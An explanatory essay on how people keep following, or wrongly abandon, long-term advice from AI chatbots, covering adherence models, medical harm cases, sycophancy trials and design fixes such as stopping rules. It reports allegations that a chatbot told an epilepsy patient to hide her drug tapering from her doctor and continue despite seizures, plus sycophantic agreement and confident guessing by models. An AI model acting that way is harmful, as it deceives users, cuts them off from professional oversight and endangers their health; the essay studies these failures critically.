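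An adviser can estimate θ as the share of recommendations the person has followed so far. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) do this in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, and update the advice as the share changes. They assume that θ stays constant, which makes the method slow to detect when someone has quit. If someone follows 90 of the first 100 recommendations and then ignores the next ten, the estimate is still 90 ÷ 110 = 82%.

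Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also point out that when a recommendation matches what the person already does, nobody can tell whether they followed it. A cautious adviser who doubts that someone will follow a better plan, and so recommends their usual habit, may therefore never learn that the person could have managed the better plan.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, take the opposite approach. Their algorithm starts with an estimate that the person will follow all the advice, and lowers it after each lapse. This produces useful evidence, but the person is harmed by the early mistakes. Someone with θ = 0.5 in the five-state example would get the demanding plan first and probably suffer for it. That may be acceptable in a video game, but it is hardly acceptable when the plan involves a drug that is dangerous to stop.

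Chen and colleagues also let θ vary with the situation and the advice, and allow the system to give no advice. In one version, each piece of advice carries a small penalty, so the system gives advice only when the expected improvement over leaving the person alone is large enough. *When not to help* (2025) also lets an AI system withhold advice, but its model assumes that the advice is always correct, so it can't represent someone who is right to ignore it.

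Another simplification is to assume that people follow a plan either completely or not at all. A person advised to run five kilometres may run three, which is neither the plan nor their old habit of staying at home. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for this by giving a probability to each action the person might take, depending on the recommendation and the circumstances. The adviser then has to learn many more probabilities than a single θ.

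Advice can change how likely people are to follow the next piece of advice. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) models a patient's capacity to engage with treatment, which can rise or fall each day depending on what the system recommends and whether the patient does it. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of following today's recommendation, being asked is a burden, and succeeding builds a habit. With one plausible set of numbers, the chance of following tomorrow's recommendation is 57% if they follow today's, 38% if they don't, and still 50% if the system asks for nothing. A system that keeps asking a struggling patient can therefore drive them away, and a day without a request may be better.

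Pulick and colleagues tested their method on simulated patients, based on data from a trial that encouraged office workers to sit less. In the worst cases, the gap between its results and the best possible was only a third to a half as large as the next-best method's. For some types of patient, simpler methods did well enough. The method assumes the system can measure every patient's engagement every day, for example through a daily check-in, but real patients who are about to quit are probably the most likely to skip it.

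## Following bad AI advice for too long

Someone who faithfully follows a harmful plan looks like an ideal user in an app's records. Much of the evidence on following bad advice for too long therefore comes from patients who ended up in hospital and families who went to court.

### Three months of sodium bromide

The best-documented case is that of a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt (sodium chloride) in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he had studied nutrition at college and, after reading about the harms of table salt, decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He bought the sodium bromide online after consulting ChatGPT.

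Bromide was a common ingredient in early 20th-century remedies for insomnia and anxiety, and bromide poisoning may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions at the time. The man had no psychiatric history. He went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the normal upper limit of 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

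His doctors never saw the conversation with ChatGPT, but judging by the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read there that bromide can replace chloride. They suspect the answer was about other uses, such as cleaning, so the chatbot may never have recommended eating bromide, although Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that it suggested the swap. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show what he read.

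The case report also doesn't record whether he went back to the chatbot during those three months, so it is unclear whether it gave him one misleading answer in the first week or encouraged him throughout, which would be a different failure.

In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None of them repeated the mistake, though Illingworth found that their answers had omissions a reader wouldn't notice. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because nobody knows the man's exact words and a different wording might still produce the old answer.

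### How a harmful plan lasts

The man had noticed acne, tiredness, insomnia, thirst and slight clumsiness, but these warning signs all have many ordinary causes. Bromide also builds up slowly. The body takes roughly 12 days to clear half of what it holds, so on a constant daily dose the level reaches about half its final value after 12 days and 94% after 48. Feeling fine in the first week was therefore poor evidence that the plan was safe. By the time the harm was obvious, the bromide had affected his mind, and he blamed his neighbour.

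Nobody had scheduled a check, either. A doctor who prescribes a new long-term drug will often arrange a follow-up appointment or blood test, which gives the patient a reason to reconsider even if nothing seems wrong. Someone with a plan from a chatbot usually has to think of scheduling a review themselves. If two people follow the same plan and it does the same small amount of harm every week, the one who reviews it and stops after four weeks suffers a thirteenth of the harm suffered by the one who notices after a year.

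Sunk costs, which are money, time or effort already spent that can't be recovered, can keep people following bad advice even after they have noticed a problem. Suppose someone has spent $600 on a course of supplements, and a blood test now suggests only a 10% chance that it will work. Finishing the course would cost another $200, and success would be worth $500 to them. They would be paying $200 for an expected benefit of $50, so they should stop. The $600 is gone either way, but many people would continue so as not to waste it.

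Past effort does matter when it has reduced the cost of finishing. If the same person needed only one more $20 bottle to complete the course, the expected $50 would justify buying it. Someone who says "I've come this far" could mean that finishing will now cost less or that stopping would waste what they've already put in, and they may not know which.

### Dropping a prescribed drug

A person who stops a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice can both abandon a good plan and keep to a bad one. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), ChatGPT helped Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, cut her daily dose of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams towards zero. Her conversations with the chatbot averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. She died of sudden unexpected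 death in epilepsy.

Her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule for reducing the drug. *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), an article by גואטה (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that they also allege the chatbot told their daughter to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue with it even when she had seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

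No court has yet tested the claim that reducing the drug contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). The claim is medically plausible because uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of this kind of death, but people who take their medicine also die this way. If the other allegations are true, the chatbot undermined the two things most likely to have ended the plan: her doctor's probable objection and the strong evidence from her seizures that she still needed the drug.

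Other people have made similar claims in lawsuits. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a suit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses, and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers another suit. These accounts come only from the plaintiffs, whereas in the bromide case doctors measured the poison in the patient's blood.

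Lawsuits can't show how common such cases are, because people don't sue when a chatbot helps them, for example by persuading them to keep taking their tablets. But *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) argues that people probably under-report harm, because few would think to search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe.

### Accepting answers without checking

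Automation bias means accepting a system's output instead of checking it. People are more prone to it when the system is usually right. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) warns that more capable medical AI can therefore raise the risk to patients, because an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks like a complete one.

Suppose one adviser is wrong 10% of the time, and its users check 80% of its answers and catch every error in the answers they check. They accept two wrong answers in every 100. A better adviser is wrong 4% of the time, but its users have relaxed and check 10% of its answers, so they accept 3.6 wrong answers in every 100.

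People don't always defer to AI, though. Wu and colleagues had 101 American doctors write treatment plans for difficult cases, some with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The AI improved their plans, but they often left out its good recommendations. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the AI's. These doctors relied on the AI too little, perhaps because they had their own views to weigh against its advice, whereas patients usually know much less than doctors.

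In a randomised trial at Oxford, members of the public made no better medical decisions with a chatbot than without one (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). The 1,298 UK adults read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man getting a severe headache after a night out, and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while the control group relied on web searches or their own judgement.

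The models had done well on standard tests of medical knowledge, so the conversations caused much of the trouble. Participants often didn't know which details to give, and small changes in wording could produce very different answers. Many replies mixed good advice with bad, and participants struggled to tell them apart. According to the press release's subtitle, chatbots are "less helpful than search engines", but the study found only that chatbot users did no better.

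The participants made decisions about imaginary patients, so the trial didn't test whether people keep to bad advice. But mixed advice could be especially hard to give up. If someone follows nine sensible diet tips and a harmful one, they may well feel better overall and credit all ten.

A friendly manner can also raise trust in false advice. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 American adults try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The dialogue was scripted and included false claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Some participants saw a version that greeted them, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter. Others saw a plainer version.

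People trusted the chattier version more. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the experiment, reports that they found it less mechanical, but not more accurate or objective. Small talk isn't evidence that health advice is sound, so the extra trust was a mistake.

Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to verify the claims. Those who used it found the claims less credible, but seeing a reminder to verify made little difference on its own. When checking was optional, 61 of 122 people did it. Because the experiment tested only false information, it can't show whether checking helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them more suspicious of everything. It also measured what people believed right after a short chat, not what they did later.

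### An adviser that agrees with the user

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it tends to affirm whatever the user already thinks. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,400 Americans for a three-week trial and analysed results from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot.

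Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm because the person was considering something unwise or had already done it, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots used GPT-4o and kept no memory of earlier conversations.

People with the flattering chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with either of the other chatbots. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked what participants had done in response to the advice, but their paper's main results cover only intentions. In the AI Security Institute trial, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to say they had followed its advice, but the researchers hadn't assigned the level of flattery at random.

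The intention to act didn't strengthen over the three weeks, and people with the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one. Flattery may do more to prolong bad plans by making people less inclined to get a second opinion. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a problem with the flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (d = 0.26) and expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18), though both effects were small. In the three-week trial, people with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one, but found it slightly less satisfying.

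Another 500 participants talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that lets users choose their chatbot's manner will probably give many of them an adviser that seldom tells them to stop.

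However, flattery doesn't always keep people on a plan. A flattering chatbot can also give someone who is tired of a good exercise programme the permission they want to quit. Whether flattery leads people to follow a bad plan for too long or abandon a good one depends on what they already want to do.

### How often the advice is bad

Overfollowing matters more when AI advice is bad more often. The doctors' experiment by Wu and colleagues was part of NOHARM, a project that tests the safety of medical AI. NOHARM uses 100 cases based on real questions that doctors sent to specialists. A panel of 29 doctors helped build the test, and at least three of them rated each of 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. An AI system loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out an important one.

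The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Specialised medical tools, which search clinical sources before answering, did best. The opinion piece *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) gives the range for widely used general models as 8.9% (GPT-5.5) to 24.5% (Llama 4 Maverick).

That overstates what the test shows about ordinary users. The cases had puzzled a doctor and were described in medical language, whereas most people ask chatbots simpler questions in their own words. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so the figures are little guide to how often a chatbot tells someone to do something dangerous. The grading was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues caution that the rates don't measure how often real patients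 come to harm.

The study also found that doing nothing for these patients would have carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every AI system did better than that, but this is a weak test because the usual alternative to a chatbot's advice is a doctor's.

Omissions are still a serious fault in a long plan. Many of the omissions in NOHARM concerned counselling and follow-up. Every step in a plan can be correct, but the plan may fail to mention the blood test that would show it isn't working, or the symptom that means the patient should stop.

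Models also differ in how often they guess when they don't have the answer. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested leading models on factual questions, using its AA-Omniscience test. The firm took the questions each model failed to answer correctly and counted how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of replying that it didn't know. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the other three from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

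| Model | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

These percentages cover only the questions that each model didn't get right, so they are not the shares of all answers that were wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 70 questions out of 100 correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 30, it gives about 18 wrong answers. If the second guesses on 4%, it gives about one. Both may seem equally fluent to the person asking.

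The questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to draw up a plan, so the table can't show which model gives the best diet or savings advice. But a single wrong fact can affect someone's behaviour for months, as may have happened to the man who ate bromide. If the answer had been "I don't know", he would at least have looked elsewhere.

### Is most everyday advice harmless?

One objection is that most AI advice is about everyday matters and is harmless even when it doesn't help. The evidence largely supports this. In the AI Security Institute trial, only 0.09% of the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful.

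Results from ordinary healthcare are also fairly reassuring. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment in which some patients had access to a chatbot and took its advice into their doctor's appointments. Doctors prescribed medicine in 88.8% of visits in the control group. For patients with the chatbot, that rate was 4.5 percentage points lower, and doctors were more likely to order tests. These patients were also 1.1 percentage points less likely to come back within two weeks. They may have recovered sooner or given up on the doctor, but the results show no sign of widespread harm. However, all of these patients saw a doctor who could correct bad advice, and someone following a chatbot's plan at home may not see one.

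Chatbots usually tell people to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited the mental health advice given by 41 models and found that 95% of the answers to patients and carers did so. But the audit tested responses to written scenarios, not conversations that continue for months. If a person ignores advice to see a doctor in week one and the chatbot goes on helping with the plan, that advice is not much use in week eight.

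A small chance of harm per reply also adds up over many replies. If each reply had an independent 0.09% chance of being harmful, someone who received 500 replies would have about a 36% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. In practice, harmful replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so most people would see none and a few would see many. Those few may not notice that the stakes are higher, since people in the UK trial followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice.

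Advice that is harmless in itself can also do harm because of what it replaces. A herbal tea won't hurt most people, but it could badly hurt someone who drinks it instead of taking insulin. Other harms are too small to notice as they happen, like the losses of the investors whose chatbot talked them into the inferior fund.

The reply is therefore a good reason not to scare people away from asking chatbots for advice, but it does little to justify leaving a plan unchecked for months. Someone can try a new stretching routine for a few weeks without much worry, but they should be far more careful with anything they will swallow every day or that replaces a prescribed drug.

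## Ways to help people continue or stop at the right time

A good method should make people more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice, because getting them to follow every plan more closely also keeps some of them on bad plans. Many experiments measure only whether people follow the advice more.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured how often people follow good and bad AI advice. In it, 400 Americans answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities such as a number of chickpeas. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers chose the advice so that half was good and half was bad. Their main score was the share of good advice people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed. If people follow 80% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, the score is 2. A persuasive message that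 raises those figures to 90% and 60% lowers the score to 1.5. The two shares still matter separately, because people who follow 20% of good advice and 5% of bad advice score 4 but miss most of the benefit.

The researchers tested three changes to the AI's replies: adding a disclaimer that told people to verify the advice, highlighting the words the model was least sure of, and leaving out the final answer so people had to work it out. Only the disclaimer reliably improved the score on the logic questions. The other two helped people reject bad advice, but people also seemed to reject more of the good advice. None of the three improved the score on the estimates. The researchers doubt that the disclaimer would keep working, since people learn to ignore a warning that appears under every reply.

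### Letting people change the advice

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can alter its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how well high school students had done on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, and knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, 68% chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 2 percentiles, about the same as the 71% who chose it when the limit was 10. Only 47% chose it when they couldn't make any changes.

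People who could adjust a model's predictions often made them worse, but they still did better overall because fewer of them relied on their own guesses, which were even less accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the test with 280 people predicting bicycle rentals. It found that 73.9% chose the model when they could adjust it, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference.

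Following the models more closely helped people in these experiments because the models' predictions were more accurate than most people's own. Neither study offered people a bad model. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that letting people adjust predictions made them more willing to use another person's predictions, by about as much as it did for an algorithm's. The freedom to adjust seems to make any kind of advice easier to accept, so it probably wouldn't protect anyone from a bad plan.

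People can safely change some parts of a good plan but not others. Someone can usually move a training session from Tuesday to Wednesday without harm, but they shouldn't shorten the gradual reduction of a steroid dose. An app could offer choices about the flexible steps and explain why the others are fixed. This is more open than quietly adjusting the plan based on how closely the adviser expects people to follow it.

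### Showing that the system learns

People may forgive an algorithm's mistakes if they can see it improving. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 452 people forecast the number of calls to a call centre. Those who had never seen the algorithm's forecasts gave its advice an average weight of 0.75. The weight was 0.40 among those who had watched it make errors for eight practice rounds without improving, and 0.64 among those who had seen its errors shrink from 12.0% to 4.5% over eight rounds.

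People preferred the improving algorithm even though its average error during practice was larger (6.3% against 5.5%). Its big errors came early, and by the last round the two algorithms were equally accurate, so it was reasonable to expect the improving one to do at least as well next time.

Labelling an algorithm as "learning" also led people to use it more across five studies with 1,167 people, reported in *Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025). Once the advice was accurate enough, further improvements increased the use of labelled algorithms more than the use of unlabelled ones, so the label may make people more responsive to good advice. However, a company can put the label on a system that isn't improving. A record of past errors is more useful because people can check it.

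### Saying in advance what may go wrong

Telling people about an adviser's errors can put them off good advice. Everyone in the test-score experiments knew the model's average error before choosing, and most refused to use its predictions unchanged. In earlier work by the same researchers, most people chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. But an honest record may protect trust later. Perhaps it did in the flood game, where people recovered from a bad first forecast.

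If a warning says when side effects should end, the patient can learn a lot by checking on that date. Suppose a patient thinks there is an 80% chance that a drug suits them. Nausea ends by week four for 90% of the people it suits and 40% of those it doesn't. If the nausea has gone by then, the patient's estimate should rise to 90%. If it hasn't, the estimate should fall to 40%:

(0.80 × 0.10) ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.40

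Warnings also have a drawback, because people who expect a side effect are more likely to notice or even feel it. None of the forecasting experiments tested this kind of warning. The evidence that unwarned patients are especially likely to stop treatment comes from medicine, and it doesn't show whether warnings also help people stop treatments that aren't working.

### Whether personalised prompts wear off

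He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, ran a four-week study of people doing daily wall-sits and crunches. Before exercising, some participants watched an AI-edited video that put their own face on a fitter person doing the exercise, while a control group got ordinary instructions. In the final week, the video group's wall-sit times had improved by about 31 percentage points more than the control group's, relative to the first day, and their crunches by about 28 points more. The video group improved faster for only about the first two weeks, then kept its lead without extending it.

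The videos had no detectable effect on how long people continued. Of the 31 people who began, 15 remained at the end, and the two groups dropped out at similar rates. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect on persistence, and participants also earned $20 for each full week. Still, it suggests that a prompt can make people try harder without making them less likely to quit.

Participants complained that the videos became repetitive, and some wanted weekly changes or goals adjusted to their progress. New material might keep the prompts interesting for longer, but they would still encourage people to continue bad plans as well as good ones. For example, a video of a stronger self gives someone with an injured knee the same encouragement as anyone else. Asking "Is your knee better or worse than last week?" would at least give people a chance to notice that they should stop.

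### Making people think before they accept

Designers sometimes slow people down on purpose, for instance by making them give a reason before they accept a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance. The versions that worked best were often the most frustrating. This is a serious drawback in a plan that lasts for months, because people may quit the plan to avoid the questions.

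It may be enough to interrupt people only when they trust the AI too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked doctors to make 30 diagnoses in a row, and other people to answer 30 science questions, with advice from a simulated AI. After each one, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

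When trust was low, the researchers then showed some participants reasons for the AI's answer, which cut their rejection of good advice at those moments by 13–31%. When trust was high, they showed others reasons the answer might be wrong, which cut their acceptance of bad advice at those moments by 10–23%. In a further experiment, the two kinds of explanation worked well together. Showing the same explanations every time helped less and sometimes did harm. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

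Srinivasan and Thomason found that trust strongly predicted reliance, although most other research finds only a weak relationship. One reason for the difference is that they averaged behaviour over many decisions at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions. Another is that they asked about trust just before the next decision, whereas a patient's trust in a doctor may be measured months before the patient stops taking a tablet.

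This method comes closest to raising good reliance while lowering bad reliance, but it would be harder to use on a long plan. People have to report how much they trust the system, because the researchers couldn't infer this well from behaviour. The system also can't identify which doubters are right. The simulated AI was correct 64–71% of the time, so encouraging people who doubted it helped on average. But giving someone on a bad plan more reasons to continue would only delay a sensible decision to quit.

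### Sunk costs and bad luck

An AI system can also help people think more clearly about whether to continue something they have started. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural research to public policy, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room for free. Some had paid a non-refundable $300, and others only a $30 deposit.

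In another scenario, participants imagined being taxi drivers who had taken a route with an 11% chance of making passengers late, rather than one with a 15% chance. Some were told the trip had gone smoothly, and others that they had got stuck and their passenger had missed a flight. All of them then chose a route for the next trip. Switching to the worse route because of one unlucky trip resembles abandoning a good plan.

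BIT randomly assigned people to no AI, an optional AI, an AI they had to message before answering, or one they had to message that asked questions instead of giving answers. The table shows how much people's choices depended on money already spent or the result of the last trip.

| Type of AI help | Extra share keeping the hotel after paying $300 rather than $30 | Extra share choosing the worse route after a missed flight |
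|---|---|---|
| None | 29 points | 32 points |
| Optional | 23 points | 26 points |
| Required, gives answers | 16 points | 10 points |
| Required, asks questions | 24 points | 25 points |

Only the AI that people were required to use and that gave them answers made a reliable difference in both scenarios. Encouraging people to reflect did little, so they seem to have benefited mostly from being told the right answer. People who had used AI did no better than anyone else when they later faced another sunk-cost decision about a cinema ticket without it, so they would apparently need help each time.

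Not all of the 29-point gap in the hotel result comes from sunk costs. People who had paid only a deposit still owed $270 if they kept the hotel, so they had more to gain by switching, although the library was the better choice either way.

Uneven dropout is a bigger problem. Of the people without AI, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use the AI that gave answers. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this difference could have produced much of the apparent benefit or hidden a harmful effect. The AI also gave muddled advice about magazine subscriptions. Adding a clearly worse option drew about 30% of people away from the cheapest subscription when they had to use the AI, compared with 10% without it.

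These scenarios had a known right answer, and the AI hadn't recommended the hotel or the route. An AI system asked to review its own plan may help less, particularly if it tends to agree with the user.

### A plan with stopping rules

People can make it easier to stop at the right time by deciding before they start what would make them stop. Researchers often do this in clinical trials so that they can't keep changing their standard as the results come in. Someone following a plan from an AI system would benefit from writing down the goal, a date by which some improvement should show, the signs that mean stopping at once, and a person to consult.

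Take someone who can run about 3.8 kilometres without a break and has a 12-week plan from a chatbot.

| Part of the plan | What the runner writes down |
|---|---|
| Goal | Run 5 km without stopping by week 12 |
| Review date | At the end of week 6, run at least 300 metres further than at the start, averaged over three test runs |
| Stop at once | Chest pain, fainting, or joint pain that causes a limp |
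| Person to consult | A physiotherapist about the joint pain; emergency services for chest pain |

The review date should be late enough to tell a good plan from a useless one. Suppose a good plan adds 100 metres a week to a runner's distance and a useless one adds nothing. Because of sleep, weather and so on, the distance on any one day varies with a standard deviation of 300 metres. The runner stops if the gain is less than half of what a good plan should have produced by then. After one week, this rule is wrong 43% of the time, whichever plan the runner is on. After six weeks, it is wrong 16% of the time, or 4% if the runner averages three test runs.

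Checking more often can lead people to abandon good plans. If the runner applies the same rule to a single run every week and quits the first time they fall short, they have an 88% chance of abandoning a good plan by week six. They can still record their runs each week, as long as they wait until the agreed date to judge the plan. Danger signs are an exception, because waiting could cause serious harm. For the same reason, a plan that involves a new drug needs an earlier review than a running plan.

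Returns are a poor guide to whether a savings plan is good, so the saver could set a date each year to check its fees, its mix of investments and when they will need the money. Losing a job or starting to borrow at a high interest rate would be a reason to pause payments immediately. A market fall would not be a reason to sell unless the saver needed the money soon. Ideally, the saver would consult someone who earns nothing from the decision.

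*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learned the right answers adjusted their reliance on AI advice to how reliable it was. But reliance started high, at 83% in one experiment. It fell to around chance only when people were already very confident in their own answer and saw that the AI was consistently unhelpful. A review date gives people on a long plan some of the feedback they lack, though the results of a test run are a much less certain guide than being told the right answers.

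None of these experiments tested the four parts together on a real plan. Researchers could give people either a sound exercise plan or a harmless but ineffective one, and randomly assign half of each group to also get stopping rules. The rules would be useful if they made people leave the ineffective plan sooner without making many more leave the sound one.

### When the advice changes

A chatbot may give different advice the next time someone asks, as GPT-4o did when researchers asked it for the same pension portfolio 100 times. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that a model's answers to online security questions could be high-quality and still differ between runs of the same prompt. Someone talking to a chatbot alone has to sort out the contradictions without other people to challenge a bad answer, as they can on a public forum.

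People can disagree about what differences between AI answers mean. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), a small interview study, four people saw several AI answers to a question about work–life balance. One noticed conflicting advice, while another said several answers increased their trust because they could find something they approved of. The second reaction is risky for someone on a long plan, who can keep asking until a chatbot gives the answer they want.

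Noticing contradictions in AI advice can help people judge whether to keep following it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that inconsistencies within an answer affected how much people relied on it. Contradictions between conversations weeks apart are much harder to spot unless the person has kept a copy of the original plan.

Before starting a plan, someone could ask the same question in several new conversations. If the answers disagree about something important, such as whether to stop a medicine, that is a good reason to ask a professional. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Once the plan has begun, it usually makes sense to change it because of new information about the person or the treatment, not just because the chatbot has suggested something else. Someone who starts a new 12-week plan every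 three weeks won't follow any of them long enough to reach a six-week review.

The model may also change while someone is following a plan. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) notes that the chatbots in the Oxford trial were probably different from the ones people were using a year later. OpenAI says its newer models answer health questions much better. But a better model may still give advice that doesn't fit the steps someone has already taken.

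Users don't always notice when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had lowered its performance. It also cites a finding that just telling people about an update can help restore trust after a failure. That could bring people back to a good adviser or to one that still has the same fault. A more useful notice would list the recommendations that have changed in the person's own plan, with the reasons.

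### The provider's interest in keeping users

One objection to reminders and encouragement is that they serve the company's interests. A business that charges a monthly subscription earns more when people stay, whether or not the plan is working. It can test thousands of messages to find those that keep people using the app, but has less reason to look for messages that would prompt people to leave when their plan isn't working.

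The company and the user often want the same thing. Someone on a good exercise plan benefits from a reminder even if the company sends it to make money. Without any prompts, more people would abandon good plans because they forgot or had a bad week. When their interests conflict, the company sometimes gains if the user stops. An insurer that pays for an expensive drug saves money when patients stop taking it, so its app might suggest stopping too soon.

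The objection is still a good reason not to leave the stopping rules to the provider alone. Users should be able to see the rules before the plan starts, and the app should remind them of the review date as prominently as it reminds them to exercise. Stopping should be as easy as continuing. A company that claims its prompts help people could test this by randomly withholding them from some users and publishing the results for everyone who started, including those who left. If the prompts increase use but don't improve people's health or savings, the company has shown only that they benefit the company.
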